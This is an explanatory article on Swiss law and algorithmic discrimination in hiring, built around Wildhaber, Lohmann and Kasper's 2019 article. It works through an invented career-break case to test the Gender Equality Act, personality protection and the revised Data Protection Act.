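# Isabelle Wildhaber on algorithmic discrimination and predictive analytics in employment

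## How the 2019 article came about and how prediction software can discriminate

Isabelle Wildhaber is a law professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland who works on employment law. In 2019 she, Melinda F. Lohmann and Gabriel Kasper published an article of some thirty pages, "Diskriminierung durch Algorithmen" (discrimination by algorithms), in the journal *Zeitschrift für Schweizerisches Recht*. They asked whether Swiss law protects people whom prediction software puts at a disadvantage at work. In *Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz*, a legal opinion for the trade union syndicom, Wildhaber and Ebert (2023) cite the article for the view that even a revised anti-discrimination law could hardly address the problem.

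People analytics means analysing data about staff and applicants to guide personnel decisions. The article's example comes from predictive analytics, the part of people analytics that uses software and past data to estimate what a person will do, such as how long an applicant would stay with the firm. Algorithmic discrimination is an unjustified disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic that an algorithm causes or helps to cause. Protected characteristics are traits, such as sex, origin, age or disability, for which the law restricts unequal treatment.

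### The research project, the conference and the survey

The article came out of "Big Data or Big Brother", a project in the Swiss National Science Foundation's research programme on big data (NFP 75). FAA-HSG's *Publikationsverzeichnis*, a publication list from the university's research institute for work, lists it among the project's results. According to FAA-HSG's *Completed research projects*, the project ran from 2017 to 2020. The team wanted to know which big-data methods Swiss firms already used on their staff, whether these methods built or damaged trust in the employer, and how firms could do better managerially, ethically and legally. It included Wildhaber, Kasper and researchers in business ethics and management. In his doctoral thesis on the subject, completed in 2021, Kasper also proposed ways to enforce data protection law more effectively against people analytics.

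Wildhaber and Lohmann, a fellow legal scholar outside the project team, had organised a conference in St. Gallen on 9 November 2018 about how to govern algorithms. Ammann and Schmidlin (2019), in *Towards an Algocracy?*, report that Wildhaber asked early on whether society was heading for an "algocracy", a world that algorithms govern and people can no longer regulate. Lohmann then presented cases of discrimination, which Ammann and Schmidlin describe as one of the greatest current challenges, and argued that human prejudice shapes algorithms. Lilian Edwards, a law professor then at Strathclyde, discussed COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess offenders and that, according to the news organisation ProPublica, produced results skewed against black people. Edwards doubted that individual data protection rights would help much, since the people affected lack power and resources,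 and wanted legislators to look at employment and equality law as well. In a closing poll, many speakers nevertheless chose data protection law as the main solution, but the data protection experts among them disagreed.

Nobody knew at the time how far Swiss employers had got with such software, so the project surveyed them to find out. *Big Data or Big Brother?*, the University of St. Gallen's description of the project, describes a planned survey of 1,200 companies. The online questionnaire went mainly to heads of personnel in 2018, and 158 large firms took part. Of these, 64.6% used at least some data-based tools for managing staff. Wildhaber and Kasper published the 2018 figures in a book chapter in 2020, and the team repeated the survey that year.

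Wildhaber and Ebert report that in the second round, tools for retaining and developing staff were the most common (63%), followed by performance management (47%), hiring (39%), the design of work and workplaces (36%) and compliance (22%). Hiring had grown fastest, by 18%. The opinion does not specify whether this means percentage points, so the 2018 share could have been 21% or about 33%. Most of the tools were simple. In hiring, firms used partly automatic analysis to make a first selection among applicants, and very few combined psychological tests with pattern and speech recognition. The figures come only from large firms that chose to answer, so they are weak evidence about Swiss employers as a whole, but they show that software was already sorting applicants at a good number of big companies when the article appeared. According to the survey, only 53% of employees understood what their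 employer was analysing.

### Building a model, and where discrimination gets in

Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues (2019) divide the algorithms that personnel departments use by what they deliver. Their paper, *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*, came from the same project. Descriptive algorithms summarise what has happened, such as absences per department. Predictive algorithms estimate how likely something is to happen. Prescriptive algorithms recommend or trigger a course of action. Their example of prediction in hiring is a system at Xerox Services, which ran call centres. Applicants completed a personality test, a cognitive skills test and multiple-choice questions about situations on the job, and the software used the answers to score how well each person would fit.

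In a hypothetical case, too many of an employer's new staff leave too soon. When 100 men and 100 women apply for its vacancies, the employer ranks them with a model that predicts how long each will stay, using career breaks as one of its inputs, and invites the top 60.

Someone has to choose the target, i.e. what the model should predict. Employers want good staff, but their databases record when people joined and left, not how good they were. Length of stay is therefore a convenient but flawed substitute. A person who does excellent work for two years and leaves counts as a failure, and if women used to leave the firm early because it refused them part-time work, the target makes leaving early look like a trait of women rather than a result of the firm's own conduct. Thouvenin, Volz and colleagues (2024), in *Diskriminierung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, a technical primer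 for lawyers, point out that developers' personal judgements enter at this early stage, when they define the model's structure and how to train it. Such judgements are hard to trace afterwards because large teams build these systems over long periods and often reuse code, databases and pre-trained models that other people made for other purposes.

Developers then train the model on data. In supervised learning, the simplest method, each record contains the inputs for a past employee and the known outcome, called the label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the thousands, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. During training, developers check that the model has not merely fitted the quirks of the training records, and they finally test it on records they held back. The result is a set of correlations, which contains no information about causes.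 Thouvenin and colleagues give the example of fondue sales and skiing accidents, which rise together because both depend on winter.

Training data reflect the past, including its discrimination. They may contain too few members of a group, in which case the model will usually make more mistakes about that group. Records on a minority may also be less complete than those on the majority. Labels, too, often depend on human opinion. If supervisors systematically rated women as less suited to a job than they were, a model trained on those ratings will underrate them too. Testing won't reveal these problems if the test records have the same defects as the training records.

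The inputs are the information about each applicant that the model uses. Here the employer includes career breaks, perhaps because former employees who had taken one left sooner on average. Women have such breaks more often than men, mostly because of children.

The model computes a score from the inputs, typically a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 would mean a 30% chance that the applicant will still be with the employer after, say, three years. The reasons for an individual score are usually hard to recover because they are spread across all the model's parameters. Thouvenin and colleagues even call it basically meaningless to ask for a self-learning system's reasons, since the answer is always that the result worked well on the training data. Scores can also be accurate on average but poor for particular people, for example when developers tuned the model to the majority or when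 an employer uses it for a kind of applicant it wasn't designed to assess.

Finally, the employer may let the software invite everyone above a certain rank or give the list to a recruiter. The recruiter may read the scores in a prejudiced way, but perhaps more often will simply follow them. It is unclear how strong this tendency is. Thouvenin and colleagues suspect that it comes less from blind faith in computers than from the awkwardness of having to justify a departure from the recommendation to one's boss. In the St. Gallen project's five company case studies, staff normally followed the system's suggestions and only occasionally overrode them, according to Wildhaber and Ebert. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues recount that the head of recruiting at Xerox Services said some managers no longer even wanted to interview.

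The employer's decisions then become data for the next version of the model. If the employer hires mostly people without career breaks, that version will have hardly any records of people with breaks who stayed, so nothing will correct the original pattern.

Wildhaber and Ebert, who cite the 2019 article on this point, group the causes of discrimination more broadly into an input phase, the model and an output phase. This broader grouping is useful in practice because different people are often in charge of each part. An employer that buys its software abroad may control only the output and may not know what the supplier did earlier.

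### Why deleting the characteristic does not help

In the invented case, the top 60 people in the ranking are 40 men and 20 women. With 100 applicants of each sex, the selection rate is 40% for men and 20% for women.

This can happen even if the model has no access to the applicants' sex. Suppose that 60 of the women and 20 of the men have a career break behind them, and that the model gives breaks so much weight that everyone with a break ranks below everyone without. The upper part of the list then consists of 80 men and 40 women. If men and women do equally well within it, the top 60 places go to 40 men and 20 women. A man and a woman with identical CVs get identical scores, yet a woman's chance of an interview is half a man's. (The weight is extreme to keep the sums simple. Several milder inputs can add up to the same result.)

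The career break is a proxy here, a seemingly neutral piece of data that correlates with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. Even if the employer removed it as well, the model could easily reconstruct it from the dates of each job, the applicant's age and the years of experience. Large data sets usually contain enough proxies to reveal a protected characteristic when combined, even if nobody intends this. Height and weight point to sex, and a postcode may point to foreign origin. Daviet notes in *Automatically rejected?*, an explainer from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, that even in anonymised applications, language skills, education and work history allow inferences about origin, age or sex.

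An employer may also use a proxy on purpose, to hide a distinction it could not make openly. The classic case is redlining in the United States, where companies refused to serve whole districts because most residents were African American. With machine learning, discrimination by proxy is usually unintended, and often the developers do not notice it either.

Nobody can discover a gap like the one between 40% and 20% without knowing who the men and women are. Removing the protected characteristic from the data therefore makes discrimination harder to detect and does little to prevent it. This problem is mostly manageable for sex but serious for religion or sexual orientation, because employers may not normally ask applicants about them, and data protection law is right to be strict here. Thouvenin and colleagues describe this as a conflict of aims, because nobody can show that a proxy for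 religion is at work without the sensitive data.

Whether the gap is unfair depends on how fairness is measured. Computer scientists speak of demographic parity when each group has the same probability of a favourable decision, and the invented model fails that test. It passes a test of individual fairness, which requires that people who are alike in everything except the protected characteristic get the same result. Several measures of fairness between groups are mathematically incompatible, so no model can satisfy them all. None of these measures is a legal test, and "proxy discrimination" is not a legal term either. For a lawyer, unequal selection rates are a reason to examine what caused them and whether the employer has a good enough justification.

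### Evidence from practice

In the best-known case, Amazon developed a system for rating applications and found during testing that it gave women's CVs lower scores. Attempts to correct this reportedly failed, and Amazon says it dropped the project before using it. The mechanism is the one described above. If men have held most of the senior posts for years, a model can pick up the imbalance and rate female candidates as less suitable.

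Daviet also reports two experiments. In one, AlgorithmWatch placed job advertisements on Facebook without choosing a target group. Facebook showed the one for truck drivers mainly to men and the one for childcare almost exclusively to women, based partly on the pictures in the advertisements, which it used to predict who would click. Discrimination can thus begin before anyone applies. The 100 men and 100 women in the invented case might already have been selected this way, and comparing invitation rates would not reveal it. In the other experiment, qualified applicants failed only because the software could not read the layout of their CVs well. That is arbitrary, and bad for the employer too, but it is discrimination only if the layout is related to a protected characteristic. Daviet gives no figures for either experiment, so although they show that these problems can occur, we cannot tell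 from them how often they do.

Google's head of legal for Switzerland and Austria argued at the 2018 conference that artificial intelligence could make safer and fairer decisions than people do. Thouvenin and colleagues partly agree. They think bias is far easier to remove from a system than from a person. It is also easier to detect, because a developer can run any number of test applications through a model and measure the differences, whereas a prejudiced recruiter handles a limited number of files and rarely leaves a provable pattern. But an unchecked model can do more damage than a recruiter, since one faulty model may sort the applicants of many firms.

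Much therefore depends on whether anyone tests the software and what they do with the results. The test data must resemble the real applicants, and the developers must make non-discrimination an explicit goal of the model, which usually makes it less accurate. Thouvenin and colleagues concede that firms left to themselves have hardly any economic incentive to do this. Amazon's failed repairs also suggest that "far easier" is optimistic.

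## The gaps the authors found in Swiss law in 2019

Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025) write in *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, a legal opinion for two federal commissions, that the first Swiss studies to warn of algorithmic discrimination date from 2019. The only study they cite for this is the article by Wildhaber, Lohmann and Kasper.

As Wildhaber and Ebert report, the three authors found that employees rarely invoke the general ban on discrimination at work because of procedural obstacles and the difficulty of proving their case. They also found that the sanctions hardly deter employers and that protection against indirect discrimination is only rudimentary. The article takes a pessimistic view of a revised anti-discrimination law. Thouvenin and colleagues cite it for a further limit, that unequal treatment is not legally discrimination unless it is linked, at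 least indirectly, to a protected characteristic.

Wildhaber and Ebert add that Swiss law protects only certain groups against private employers, but they do not cite the article for this. There are thus three separate problems: the law may not cover the characteristic in question, a rejected applicant may be unable to get proof, or the software may disadvantage a group that matches no protected characteristic. Legislators could solve the first by protecting more characteristics, but that would do little for applicants without evidence and nothing for groups that still match none of the characteristics listed.

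### The constitutional ban and private employers

Art. 8 para. 2 of the Federal Constitution bans discrimination on grounds such as origin, sex, age, language and disability, and the list is open. The Federal Supreme Court finds discrimination only when a disadvantage amounts to degradation or exclusion because it is tied to something that people cannot give up, or can give up only with difficulty, such as their origin. The discrimination need not be intentional. The state can justify such treatment if it serves an important and legitimate public interest and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. According to Thouvenin and colleagues, this test is strict for origin and easier to pass for age.

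The ban applies to public authorities at every level, including when they hire staff. If a cantonal tax office rejects an applicant based on a software recommendation, the applicant can therefore invoke the ban. Applicants generally cannot invoke it against a private firm, because the courts and most Swiss scholars hold that fundamental rights have no direct effect between private parties. The one exception is the right of women and men to equal pay for work of equal value. Wildhaber and Ebert would welcome a wider direct effect where one side has much more power than the other, as an employer with such software does, but that is a minority view. A claim against a private employer must therefore rest on a statute or on the protection of personality, the general private-law protection of a person's dignity and identity.

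### The invented case under the Gender Equality Act

The Gender Equality Act is such a statute for sex discrimination. It bans direct and indirect discrimination in working life, expressly including hiring, and applies to private employers. It does not distinguish between human and machine decisions, so an employer that selects applicants with software remains responsible for the result.

In the invented case, 100 men and 100 women applied, 20 of the men and 60 of the women had a career break, and the employer invited 40 men and 20 women. Under the Act, an employer directly discriminates if it openly relies on sex or uses a criterion that only one sex can meet, such as pregnancy. A career break is neither, since 20 of the men had one too. Braun Binder and colleagues interpret direct discrimination more broadly. They argue that if the inputs merely stand in for sex, women lose out because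 they are women, and that employers could otherwise escape the rule by using proxies. In their view, a system that recommends only men discriminates directly, even if nobody can tell which inputs it used.

The invented model is harder to classify. It looks more like indirect discrimination, because the model marks down men with a break as heavily as women with one, and does not mark down women without one. It would look more like direct discrimination if the model also marked down women without a break because other inputs revealed their sex. The classification matters because an employer can justify direct discrimination only in very narrow circumstances, for example to protect pregnant employees.

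A neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory only if it affects one sex much more than the other. Swiss courts have no fixed threshold for this in hiring. In disputes over pay in "women's jobs", the Federal Supreme Court has said that an occupation normally counts as typically female if substantially more than 70% of its workers are women. It has also referred to decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union in which women made up more than 80% of the disadvantaged group whenever the figures were known. The difference in treatment must also be significant, and the Federal Supreme Court has accepted a 15% difference in pay as significant.

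Whether the invented case meets the thresholds depends on whom one counts. Of the 80 applicants with a career break, 60 are women. That is 75%, which is more than 70%, though perhaps not substantially more, and less than 80%. Of the 140 people whom the employer did not invite, 80 are women, or 57%. The government's 1993 explanatory report on the bill used a more generous formula, which requires only that one sex meet the criterion proportionally far more often than the other. Here 80% of the men and 40% of the women have no career break, so men meet the criterion twice as often.

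The choice of formula matters even more in occupations where few women apply. If only 20 of 120 applicants were women, and the proportions of women and men with a break stayed the same, 12 women and 20 men would have one. Women would then make up 37.5% of the people with a break, far below either figure, although each woman would be just as disadvantaged as before. A test based on women's share of the disadvantaged group is therefore weakest in male-dominated jobs. The test was developed for pay disputes, and courts need not apply it to hiring. But Thouvenin and colleagues infer from the 70% figure that only a few cases will legally count as indirect discrimination, which fits the article's criticism that protection in this area is weak.

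If the effect is large enough, the employer can still justify the criterion with an objective reason, provided that its use is proportionate. Keeping staff for longer is a sensible aim, but the employer would have to explain why a career break predicts early departure so strongly that everyone with a break should rank below everyone without one. If women with breaks used to leave because the firm refused them part-time work, offering part-time work would be a milder way to keep them. If a case reaches this stage, a court might well reject the justification.

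### What a rejected woman can prove and win

In Swiss civil law, people who claim a right must normally prove the facts behind it. Art. 6 of the Gender Equality Act eases this burden. If the claimant makes discrimination plausible, the court presumes it and the employer must disprove it. But Art. 6 covers only the allocation of tasks, working conditions, pay, training, promotion and dismissal. It does not cover hiring, although the ban on discrimination in Art. 3 does. Braun Binder and colleagues suggest that evidence of systematic differences in hiring or promotion may be enough to make the employer explain itself. The wording of Art. 6 supports this for promotion but not for hiring.

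If the same model ranked 200 of the firm's own employees for promotion, a woman could point to the 40 men and 20 women and demand an explanation, but an outside applicant with the same figures must prove the discrimination in full.

She is also unlikely to have the figures she needs to prove discrimination. A comparison with one man will not help her, since identical CVs get identical scores. She has to show how the criterion affected women as a group, which requires knowing who else applied, who had a career break and whom the employer invited. Art. 8 of the Act lets a rejected applicant who alleges discrimination demand written reasons, but the employer could truthfully answer that it expected other candidates to stay longer. That answer would not reveal the career-break criterion or its effect on the other 199 applicants, and the right of access under data protection law does not extend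 to other people's data.

The remedy is also small. Under Art. 5, a rejected applicant can claim compensation but not the job. The maximum is three months' salary for the whole post, however many people sue. With a monthly salary of 6,000 francs, the employer would owe at most 18,000 francs, or an average of 1,800 each if ten women claimed successfully. Applicants must also sue within three months of learning of the rejection, which leaves little time to find out how a model works. An employer that processes thousands of applications has little to fear from this, so the article's criticism of the sanctions is convincing at least for hiring.

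Art. 7 allows equality organisations and employee associations that have existed for at least two years to sue in their own name if the outcome is likely to affect a considerable number of employment relationships. Such suits fit discrimination by software, which applies one pattern to many people. However, the court can only declare that there was discrimination, not award the women money. The organisation faces the same problem of evidence, because the eased burden of proof does not apply to hiring in its suit either.

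In a report of May 2016, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, had already found gaps in private-law protection against discrimination. It thought that the small number of court cases might mean that people did not know their rights or found them too complicated, and that procedural obstacles, above all problems of proof, might weaken the existing rules. Wildhaber and Ebert note that it nevertheless rejected an explicit ban on discrimination in private law. The article's point about proof was therefore not new, but software makes the problem worse because an applicant may not even have a careless remark from a recruiter as evidence.

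### The same figures for origin

Suppose now that 100 applicants are of Swiss origin and 100 are of foreign origin, and that the software treats years spent working abroad as a career break. Again, 20 applicants of Swiss origin and 60 of foreign origin have a "break", and the employer invites 40 applicants of Swiss origin and 20 of foreign origin. The Gender Equality Act does not apply to this case. The table compares the legal options a rejected applicant would have against a private employer.

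| | Sex | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ban on indirect discrimination | Yes | No |
| Eased burden of proof | For promotion, pay, dismissal and other listed matters, but not for hiring | None |
| Right to written reasons for a rejection | Yes | No comparable right |
| Money | Compensation of up to three months' salary per post | Damages for proven loss, and money for non-material harm only if the injury is serious |
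| Suits by organisations | Declaration that there was discrimination | Order to stop or undo an infringement of personality, or a declaration |

That leaves the protection of personality. Art. 328 of the Code of Obligations, which contains the Swiss law of contract, requires employers to protect the personality of their employees. Scholars disagree on whether it already protects applicants. The Federal Supreme Court said in 2008 that it does, without much explanation. If it does not, applicants can still turn to Art. 28 of the Civil Code, which protects everyone against infringements of personality.

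Neither provision mentions indirect discrimination. According to Braun Binder and colleagues, the Federal Supreme Court has so far found indirect discrimination only in cases about sex. They think Art. 28 probably does not cover it, because the article protects individuals and not groups. Thouvenin and colleagues add that for other characteristics the courts might require a share even higher than 70%. An applicant of foreign origin would therefore do better to argue that the years abroad are a proxy for origin and that the discrimination is direct. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, particularly as the software also marks down the 20 people of Swiss origin who have worked abroad.

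Applicants who are citizens of EU or EFTA states can also rely on the ban on discrimination in the agreement on the free movement of persons. A Portuguese citizen may thus have a claim that a Kosovar citizen, or a Swiss citizen whose parents came from Kosovo, does not. Criminal law bans racial discrimination too, but apart from public incitement and degradation, the ban covers the refusal of services offered to the general public, and a job hardly counts as such a service.

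Swiss law treats age similarly to origin. The constitution lists age, but no statute covers age discrimination by private employers, so employees must rely on the protection of personality.

Switzerland had a special statute on disability in 2019, but its employment rules covered only federal staff. It also barred private firms that offer services to the public from discriminating against disabled customers, but only when the unequal treatment was especially crass. A person with a reading disability who failed a private employer's online test because everyone got the same amount of time therefore had no claim under the statute. Thouvenin and colleagues use a very similar example, an exam, to illustrate discrimination by equal treatment, which occurs when people in different situations need different treatment and do not get it. A separate statute bans discrimination based on genetic make-up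 and also binds private parties, but few employers can have such data.

### What the general clauses have achieved in court

A list of protected characteristics may matter less than it seems, because the general clauses can already reach serious cases. The protection of personality is not confined to particular groups, so in principle it covers everyone. Wildhaber and Ebert say it can cover age, criminal records, character traits and smoking. They accept that Art. 328 could be a suitable instrument against algorithmic discrimination and that the courts could develop it without a new statute.

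Swiss courts have used the general clauses against private employers. In 2005 a labour court in Lausanne ruled for a woman after an employer cited her dark skin in refusing to hire her. In 2006 the Zurich labour court ruled against a cleaning firm that had decided not to employ people from the Balkans. Courts in Arbon and Bern held that employers had abused their right of dismissal by firing Muslim women who refused to take off their headscarves. Such a dismissal remains valid, but the employee gets compensation. In 2023 the Federal Supreme Court ruled for a man whose employer had done nothing about repeated racist abuse by others at work and then dismissed him when he fell ill.

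The Zurich case is the most relevant to software because the firm excluded a whole group. If an employer instructed its software to reject everyone from the Balkans, a court could presumably treat this the same way. But in all these cases the employer's reason or conduct was known, so none of the claimants had to infer discrimination from the results of a selection process. Both hiring cases also come from courts of first instance, and two is a small number for a country where employers make hiring decisions every day.

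Under the Federal Supreme Court's demanding test, unequal treatment breaches Art. 328 only if the employer places an employee clearly below a large number of others without an objective reason, in a way that expresses hurtful contempt for that person. Merely favouring a few individuals is allowed. The court designed this test for a victim whom the employer singles out. In the invented case, the employer treats 80 people badly at once, and no one there despises any of them. Braun Binder and colleagues report that the court has so far applied Art. 328 only to individuals and small groups, and according to a leading commentary on employment law, the article does not cover larger groups. A court could see contempt in the indifference of an employer who never checked its software, but no Swiss court seems to have done so.

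The general clauses do offer one procedural advantage. Under Art. 89 of the Civil Procedure Code, associations of national or regional importance can sue for infringements of the personality rights of the groups they represent. An anti-racism organisation could thus ask a court to stop an employer from using a model, but it would first have to persuade the court that the model infringes those rights, and it could not claim damages. The reply therefore holds for open discrimination, but for hidden statistical patterns it depends mostly on what the courts might do in future. According to the article, people also seldom use the clauses.

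### Groups that match no protected characteristic

A model can also disadvantage people in ways that none of these rules cover. Suppose it predicts that applicants who live more than 50 minutes from the workplace will leave sooner, and ranks them last. If men and women, young and old, and people of every origin are equally likely to live that far away, nobody suffers discrimination in the legal sense. The same is true if the model gives a low rank to people who apply late at night or whose CVs contain a certain combination of hobbies. Thouvenin and colleagues cite the article for this point.

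The open list in the constitution does not help much here, even where a public employer is involved. Courts can recognise new characteristics, and ideas about what deserves protection have changed over time. But courts look for traits that people cannot easily give up and that have led to stigma in the past. People with long commutes have no such history. When software forms a group, its members may not know that the group exists, and it may disappear when the developers retrain the model. Art. 328 could cover some cases because it protects personality rather than particular groups, but Wildhaber and Ebert point out that not every lifestyle choice is part of a person's personality.

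Combinations of protected characteristics are a borderline case. Suppose the 200 applicants consist of 50 men and 50 women of Swiss origin and 50 men and 50 women of foreign origin. The employer invites 10 men and 20 women of Swiss origin, and 20 men and 10 women of foreign origin. The totals are 30 for each sex and 30 for each origin, so a check for sex or origin alone shows no difference. Yet women of foreign origin are half as likely to be invited as women of Swiss origin. Men of Swiss origin are unlikely to do equally badly in practice, as they do here, but totals can still partly hide a real disadvantage. According to Braun Binder and colleagues, Swiss courts examine each characteristic separately, and there are no concrete proposals for handling such combinations.

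Whether the law should protect people with long commutes is a separate question. Employers have to choose on some basis, and a long commute is at least a plausible reason to expect that someone will leave. Rejecting someone for it does not degrade them as rejecting them for their skin colour does. The stronger argument for protection is scale. Someone who loses one job over an odd correlation can apply elsewhere, but that is little help if most employers in the industry use the same model. Anti-discrimination law is poorly suited to this problem because legislators have to name each protected characteristic in advance. This may be one reason the authors expected so little from a revision.

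## The remedies proposed and the steps taken up to 2024

The 2019 article argues that a revised anti-discrimination law would do little about algorithmic discrimination. If that is right, help for applicants has to come from other parts of the law or from employers. In 2023 Wildhaber and Ebert saw more promise in data protection law and, above all, in collective participation rights, which let a firm's employees, usually through elected representatives, learn about the employer's plans and comment on them. Wildhaber and Ebert do not cite the article for this preference, so it may not have been the view of all three authors in 2019. Kasper's thesis and much of Wildhaber's later work went in this direction, while Lohmann joined a group of scholars who had more faith in the courts.

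### The working group of 2019 and a reply from six scholars

In December 2019 a working group from several federal departments reported to the Federal Council on the challenges of artificial intelligence. The group saw essentially no need for regulation, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) by Braun Binder, Burri, Lohmann and colleagues. The Federal Council adopted guidelines on AI in November 2020, but only for the federal administration. The article calls Switzerland largely passive and points out that its legislators had adapted the law to blockchain technology surprisingly fast.

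The six authors wanted targeted changes to existing statutes rather than a Swiss "AI act", because AI raises different questions in many areas of law. They wanted the government to appoint a broad commission of experts without delay to prepare the changes. They also considered a general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

Their main idea was that courts could treat discrimination by private parties as an infringement of personality under Art. 28 of the Civil Code. Trivial cases would not qualify, since an infringement must reach a certain intensity, and employers could still justify unequal treatment with an objective reason. Parliament would need to consider a general ban only if this did not work. A rejected applicant of foreign origin would gain a clearer claim against a private employer without a new statute, but someone would first have to sue, with the same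 lack of evidence as before. The proposal is noticeably more optimistic than the 2019 article. Two of the six, Braun Binder and Thouvenin, also co-wrote the 2025 opinion, in which they doubt that Art. 28 covers indirect discrimination.

### What employers could do without a new law

Members of the St. Gallen project had meanwhile looked at what firms could do themselves. In 2019, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, including Wildhaber and Kasper, worried that algorithm-based personnel decisions would push employees to merely comply rather than act on their own convictions. They recommended teaching people to question data, raising ethical awareness, involving those affected in designing the software, and private oversight by civil society.

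In 2021 Ebert, Wildhaber and the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl proposed a more systematic approach, "privacy due diligence". It builds on the idea that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and must therefore look for risks before harm occurs. The 2023 legal opinion extends this approach to algorithmic systems at work in general. AlgorithmWatch CH's *How employees can influence the use of algorithms in their workplace*, a summary of the opinion, lists four steps. First, the employer assesses the system's effects on people and consults the workforce. It then changes its procedures to reduce the risks, measures whether the changes work, and tells those concerned what it has done, for example by publishing the assessment.

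In the invented case, the employer would compare the invitation rates for men and women before relying on the ranking. After finding rates of 40% for men and 20% for women, it would give career breaks less weight or none, then check the next round of applications. This would help a woman with a career break more than a lawsuit would, because she might get the interview. But the comparison requires data on protected characteristics, and collecting data on origin or religion conflicts with data protection law. Barth and Wildhaber wrote an article about this conflict in 2023, which FAA-HSG lists as "Diversity Monitoring".

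The bigger weakness is that nobody can force the employer to do any of this. Firms seldom consulted anyone who speaks for the people affected. In the 2018 survey, 59.6% of the firms brought in consultants when designing or using their tools, but only 10.5% involved trade unions and none worked with civil society.

It is also unclear who in the firm would feel responsible. In the case studies, employees thought their boss was obviously responsible for a decision based on software, while managers tended to blame the technology. Ebert and Wildhaber wrote a separate paper in 2021 on responsibility and liability for people analytics tools, and in July 2024 Wildhaber published an article on approaches to AI liability in Switzerland.

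### Limits on the data an employer may use

Art. 328b of the Code of Obligations already limits employers, who may process data about employees only if the data concern their suitability for the job or are necessary to perform the employment contract. The rule applies to applicants by analogy.

Wildhaber and Ebert argue that Art. 328b does not cover an employer's analysis of its successful employees to build a profile that prediction software can use to judge applicants, because the analysis does not serve those employees' own contracts. They think that many such analyses would fail if challenged under data protection law. But only the employees in the training data could object, not the applicant whom the model later rejects. An employer can also avoid the problem by using so many records that it can no longer identify anyone, since the Data Protection Act does not apply to anonymous data.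 Wildhaber and Ebert are uneasy about this exception, because analysing anonymous data can still harm a whole group.

Wildhaber and Ebert also conclude that data unrelated to work should be excluded, even if a correlation with performance is proven. This is the only one of the proposals that clearly helps people who match no protected characteristic. If software marked applicants down for their hobbies or for applying late at night, they could object to the use of the data without having to show discrimination. The proposal would do less for the woman in the invented case, because her career break is part of her working history. Wildhaber and Ebert would apply the rules on handwriting analysis and psychological tests to software that examines an applicant's personality. The applicant must expressly agree beforehand, the analysis must be limited to suitability for the job, and the results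 must be comprehensible, reliable and objective.

It is uncertain how far courts would follow them. Swiss law has hardly settled which data may count towards suitability, and the Federal Supreme Court weakened Art. 328b in 2021 by holding that employers can justify processing that goes beyond the article with the person's consent, an overriding interest or a statutory basis. Employers can easily get employees' consent, but it isn't necessarily voluntary, and applicants who want the job are hardly freer to refuse. About 60% of the surveyed employers relied on a general clause in the employment contract. One employee in the case studies wondered how voluntary it was to opt in to a system if the likely alternative was a consultant watching you work for a whole day.

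### Automated individual decisions under the revised Data Protection Act

The revised Data Protection Act took effect on 1 September 2023. Art. 19 now requires an employer that collects personal data to tell the person what the data are for, who will receive them and who is responsible for processing them. If the processing may pose a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights, Art. 22 requires an impact assessment, in which the employer describes the processing, evaluates the risks and sets out its countermeasures. The assessment resembles the due diligence procedure but is a legal duty.

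Art. 21 deals with automated individual decisions. It covers a decision that rests exclusively on automated processing and that has legal consequences for a person or affects them considerably. Losing the chance of a job arguably meets the second condition. A rejected applicant then has three rights:

- The employer must inform her that the decision was automated.
- On request, she can state her point of view and have a human review the decision.
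- Under Art. 25, which governs access to one's own data, she can ask for the logic on which the decision was based.

The duty to inform and the right to review do not apply if the applicant expressly agreed to an automated decision, so an employer might try to obtain her agreement in the application form. They also do not apply if the decision concerns a contract and grants what she asked for, but this exception does not affect an applicant who was rejected. Anyone who deliberately fails to give the required information risks a fine of up to 250,000 francs, although the authorities prosecute only if someone files a complaint. In theory, the fine is a much stronger deterrent than the three months' salary under the Gender Equality Act.

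The word "exclusively" limits the protection that Art. 21 gives. In the invented case, if the software automatically rejects the 80 applicants with a career break and a recruiter reads the other 120 applications and picks 60, the 80 can invoke Art. 21 because no human considered them, but the 60 whom the recruiter turned down cannot. If the recruiter instead receives a ranking of all 200, looks through it and invites the top 60, the same 40 men and 20 women get an interview, but none of the 140 others has any of the three rights, because a human made the final choice.

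An applicant could reasonably argue that a recruiter who merely confirms a list has not assessed the applications, and that the decision therefore still rests exclusively on the software. But she would need to know how the recruiter worked, and Art. 19 does not expressly oblige the employer to mention that software ranked her.

To estimate jobseekers' chances on the labour market, Austria's public employment service wanted to use a statistical model that gave women and people with disabilities lower chances. Braun Binder and colleagues recount in their 2021 article that the data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020 and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the prohibition that December. The dispute was mainly about whether the service had a sufficient legal basis for processing the data, but the court also considered it unproven that caseworkers would adopt the predictions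 without questioning them.

Wildhaber and Ebert conclude that involving a human is not enough. Most workplace systems only support decisions, so they fall outside Art. 21 even if people rarely depart from their recommendations. A 2023 parliamentary initiative would extend the rules to decisions based substantially on AI, and the 2025 opinion also discusses such an extension.

Where the three rights apply, it is hard to say how much they would achieve. The reviewer works for the same employer and may well reach the same result. The right to learn the logic behind a decision may be more useful. If the employer had to disclose that career breaks count heavily against an applicant, she would know which criterion to challenge, but not how it affected the men and women who applied. However, in 2021 Braun Binder and colleagues found it largely unclear what would satisfy the requirements, and noted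 that the Swiss Act lacked the more precise rules that the European Commission had just proposed for high-risk AI. Data protection law also does little to make training data representative, and its principle of processing as little data as possible may even work against this.

Decisions under the corresponding EU rule suggest that the right to know the logic behind an automated decision can have some effect. In April 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Wildhaber and Ebert, the court treated allocating rides, calculating prices and blocking accounts on suspicion of fraud as automated decisions, and held that the companies must disclose which factors influence them. Those drivers already worked through the platforms, and several of them sued. A single job applicant rejected once has less reason to sue and less evidence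 to support a claim.

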